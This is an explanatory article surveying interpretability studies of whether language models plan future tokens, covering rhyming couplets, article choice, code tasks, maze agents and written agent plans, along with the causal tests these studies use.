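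Ordinary training did only slightly better than myopic training. In a small language model with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters, the error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. That is like choosing among 27 equally likely tokens instead of 30. A model that could not read earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, which is like choosing among about 206. Most of the benefit of earlier text therefore didn't depend on pre-caching. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Ordinary models also learned an artificial task that required advance computation, which myopic models failed to learn.

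Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A language model uses the same weights at every token, so a computation it learns because it helps at some tokens will also run at others where it doesn't help. In a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, this sharing seems to have contributed more than pre-caching to the representation of squares that didn't affect the next move.

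All three explanations concern how training produced the information, not how the model uses it. For example, a model has to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an". Representing "accountant" helps the model choose the current token, so even myopic training could produce that representation, but the representation can also be a very short plan. To find out whether a represented word is a plan, researchers have to change the representation and see what the model writes.

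### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable copy of part of the network from 30 million features, which are artificial units that each tend to be active for one recognisable thing, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with "it". They traced which features promoted which others in the copy, then tested the result by changing the strength of those features in the original model.

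The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's next line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of that line.

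When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The phrase leading up to the rhyme changed as well as the last word. When the researchers traced the word "like" in the original line, they found that the "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which explains why the phrase changed.

The researchers could also make the model end a line with a word that didn't rhyme. When they suppressed both candidates and strengthened a feature for "green", "green" became a likely ending, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the published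 successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

### The rhyme under the four tests

Evidence that the decoded word predicts the ending is limited. The model represented two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and used one. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often the stronger candidate becomes the final word, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. A reader who saw "carrot" and "grab it" might also guess "rabbit", so a fair test would check whether the decoded word predicts the ending better than guesses based on the first line.

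For a couplet, changing the goal means changing the sound the second line has to match. Lindsey and colleagues did this inside the network by replacing the features for the rhyming sound, which changed the probabilities of the final words. A closer match to moving a rat's food would be to change the last word of the first line, then decode the planned word at the line break, before the model writes the second line.

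The evidence in this case is strongest for dependence. The model could have rhymed with "habit" instead, but it needed "rabbit" to produce that particular line. The injections are good evidence of sufficiency because the researchers chose the word and the model usually wrote a line that led to it. This evidence is stronger because the injected word "green" spoiled the rhyme, so the model was not simply returning to a good solution.

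The link from "rabbit" to "like a" is evidence of read-out, because a later part of the computation used the planned word well before the end of the line. However, the tracing method treats the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the attention heads carry the information to the right place. The researchers also get a satisfying explanation with it for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose this example because it worked.

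### Criteria for other models and tasks

A single couplet can't show how common this is. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turns the example into two conditions for planning. The representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" even without that representation, so this would be forward planning only.

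*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets similar criteria that a partly automated procedure can check. A feature must promote a particular future token, and suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the future token from the text. If the feature matters only immediately before that token appears, the paper calls the process improvisation.

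Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, completed the couplet with "a crunchy habit", but no feature met the criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. A model can therefore write the same kind of rhyme with or without a plan, and we can't tell which from the finished poem.

The researchers then examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of this model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. Some cases were unclear because the future token already appeared in the prompt, and others because suppressing a feature made the model write nonsense. The base version solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it was planning towards both a correct and an incorrect formula, and suppressing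 a feature for the incorrect one led it to the right answer.

One of the planned tasks was to sort a list of pairs by their second value, which has index 1 in this programming language. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that came later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never wrote "1".

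This is weaker evidence than the rhyme, because anything that made the model close the bracket would also have left no place for "1". A stricter experiment would replace the plan for "1" with a plan for "0", the index of the first value. If the model still wrote the comma and then sorted by the first value, the plan would have guided the code as "green" guided the poem.

### Does planning grow with size?

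Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

Features for the coming noun influenced this choice. Removing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and multiplying their strength by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Strengthening random features didn't help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers kept the noun features from changing any other features, so intermediate features seem to carry much of the influence from the noun to the article. Some models that usually failed also had such noun features, but fewer of the features were active when the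 models failed.

Couplets gave a different result. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers strengthened the features for another sound at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The earlier words of the second line also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and kept the features strengthened, the model was as likely to supply the new rhyme after the original line as after the rewritten one. It seems to write most of the line before looking back for the rhyme sound near the end.

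Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach the more generous conclusion that models plan from one billion parameters upwards. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and steered each from one rhyming sound to another by changing its activations at a single token. One line by Gemma2 9B changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether a model had prepared for the rhyme earlier in the line, they deleted the line's last word and the whole of the line before it, then let the model fill in the ending. Every model produced the intended sound more often than chance, which they took as evidence of planning.

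Hanna and Ameisen left the steering in place, so the model already had the information it needed for the new rhyme, and better preparation may have made little difference. Maar and colleagues instead removed the first line, so that only the wording of the second could suggest the ending. But a phrase such as "in a golden" can suggest "light" even if the model started preparing for that word only three words before it. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features that seem to plan short phrases such as "in the night". Both sets of results fit models that prepare for a rhyme over a few words but rarely over a whole line.

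Where researchers steer the model also matters. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line is a little like changing the prompt, in that the model may continue as if the line had ended in a different word. Changing them at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used activation patching to compare the two places. They used pairs of first lines that ended in words such as "fright" and "fear". The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer at once.

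| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Linear probes could also decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the Qwen and Llama models, but the information there had almost no effect on the rhyme. Size alone doesn't explain the difference from Gemma 3 27B, because the Llama model is more than twice as large. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

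The Gemma models also provide evidence of read-out. Ma and Rui patched the line break in Gemma 3 27B at only the most effective layer, which switched 63 per cent of the rhymes. Changing only what five attention heads had carried there from the rhyme word switched 57 per cent, while changing random sets of heads had no effect. These figures are rough because they come from five pairs of first lines. Maar and colleagues traced a later stage in Gemma2 9B, where two heads carry the rhyme from the first line to the words of the second. In four examples, patching those heads reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering.

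### Decoding an agent's next moves

A rhyme is one word, but an agent may need a plan with many steps. How far ahead a model represents its output depends partly on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before each token contains about later tokens. In sequences that followed a formal grammar, this information decreased steadily with distance. In path-finding problems, the computation contained much more information about distant tokens. These measurements address only the first test, prediction.

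Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to decode a whole route from an agent. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which moved through mazes of 7 to 15 squares on a side, given as text, and reasoned in writing before each move. They trained a small network on 3,000 runs to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations, all at once so that an early guess couldn't help with a later one.

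This decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time from activations after the written reasoning, and 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before it. It predicted longer sequences of moves better from the earlier activations, getting the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would do that about 0.1 per cent of the time.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because an agent crossing open floor often repeats its last move. After getting the first move right, the decoder needed only about 65 per cent accuracy on each of the next four to reach 7.3 per cent for all five moves. A rule that repeated the first move might do nearly as well in open mazes. The score may also have been higher after reasoning simply because the model had written down its next move.

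The researchers tested whether the activations affected the moves. They took activations from mazes in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and patched them into the original run. Patching single layers at the tokens the probes had read didn't change the agent's choice. The choice changed only when they patched all layers at once, either at the tokens that described the maze or at those just before the answer. The information the probes found may be a by-product that the model doesn't use to choose moves, or the single-layer patches may have failed because the model could still recover the original maze from the prompt.

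The route passes the prediction test only weakly, and tests so far have found no evidence that the agent depends on it. Arghal and colleagues moved the goal for the patching experiments, but they didn't report whether the decoded route moved with it or trace a read-out.

Their agent is well suited to a stricter test of prediction. When the researchers put a useless key in the maze, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. If the route decoded before the detour led to the key in those runs, but not in similar runs where the agent left the key alone, it would predict the agent's particular mistakes.

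### Plans written as text

Many agents write a plan before they act, and reading it doesn't require a probe. But the agent may not follow the plan, or may act the same way without it, so finding out whether the plan guides the agent still requires a causal test.

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how much a written plan affects the computation before each later action. Their agent, based on Llama 3.1 70B, carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as heating an object and putting it away. They asked it for a step-by-step plan early in each of 80 tasks. They then gave the model the same history of actions and observations with and without the request and the plan, and compared its activations. The difference was 0.453 just before the first action after the plan, on a scale where 0 means that the activations point in the same direction. Before the second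 action, it was 0.110, about a quarter as large.

The agent may still have been following the plan. By the second action, both histories contained the first action and the reasoning behind it, which may have repeated part of the plan. The histories also differed in length, so some of the effect may have come from length rather than the plan's content. In an exploratory test with a Qwen3 model that reasons at length, the difference grew over time instead.

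In a separate experiment with 150 runs per condition, the agent succeeded in 56.7 per cent of runs when it could see its full history. It succeeded in 22.0 per cent when it could see only its instructions and the last four messages, and in 20.7 per cent when the plan was added back, a difference of only two runs. The plan was evidently not enough without a record of what the agent had already seen and done.

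Neither experiment tested whether the agent would have followed a different plan. To test this, an experimenter could replace the written plan with another that also completes the task, such as one that visits the rooms in a different order, and remove any earlier reasoning that mentions the original plan. If the agent then visited the rooms in the new order, the written plan would be guiding its actions.
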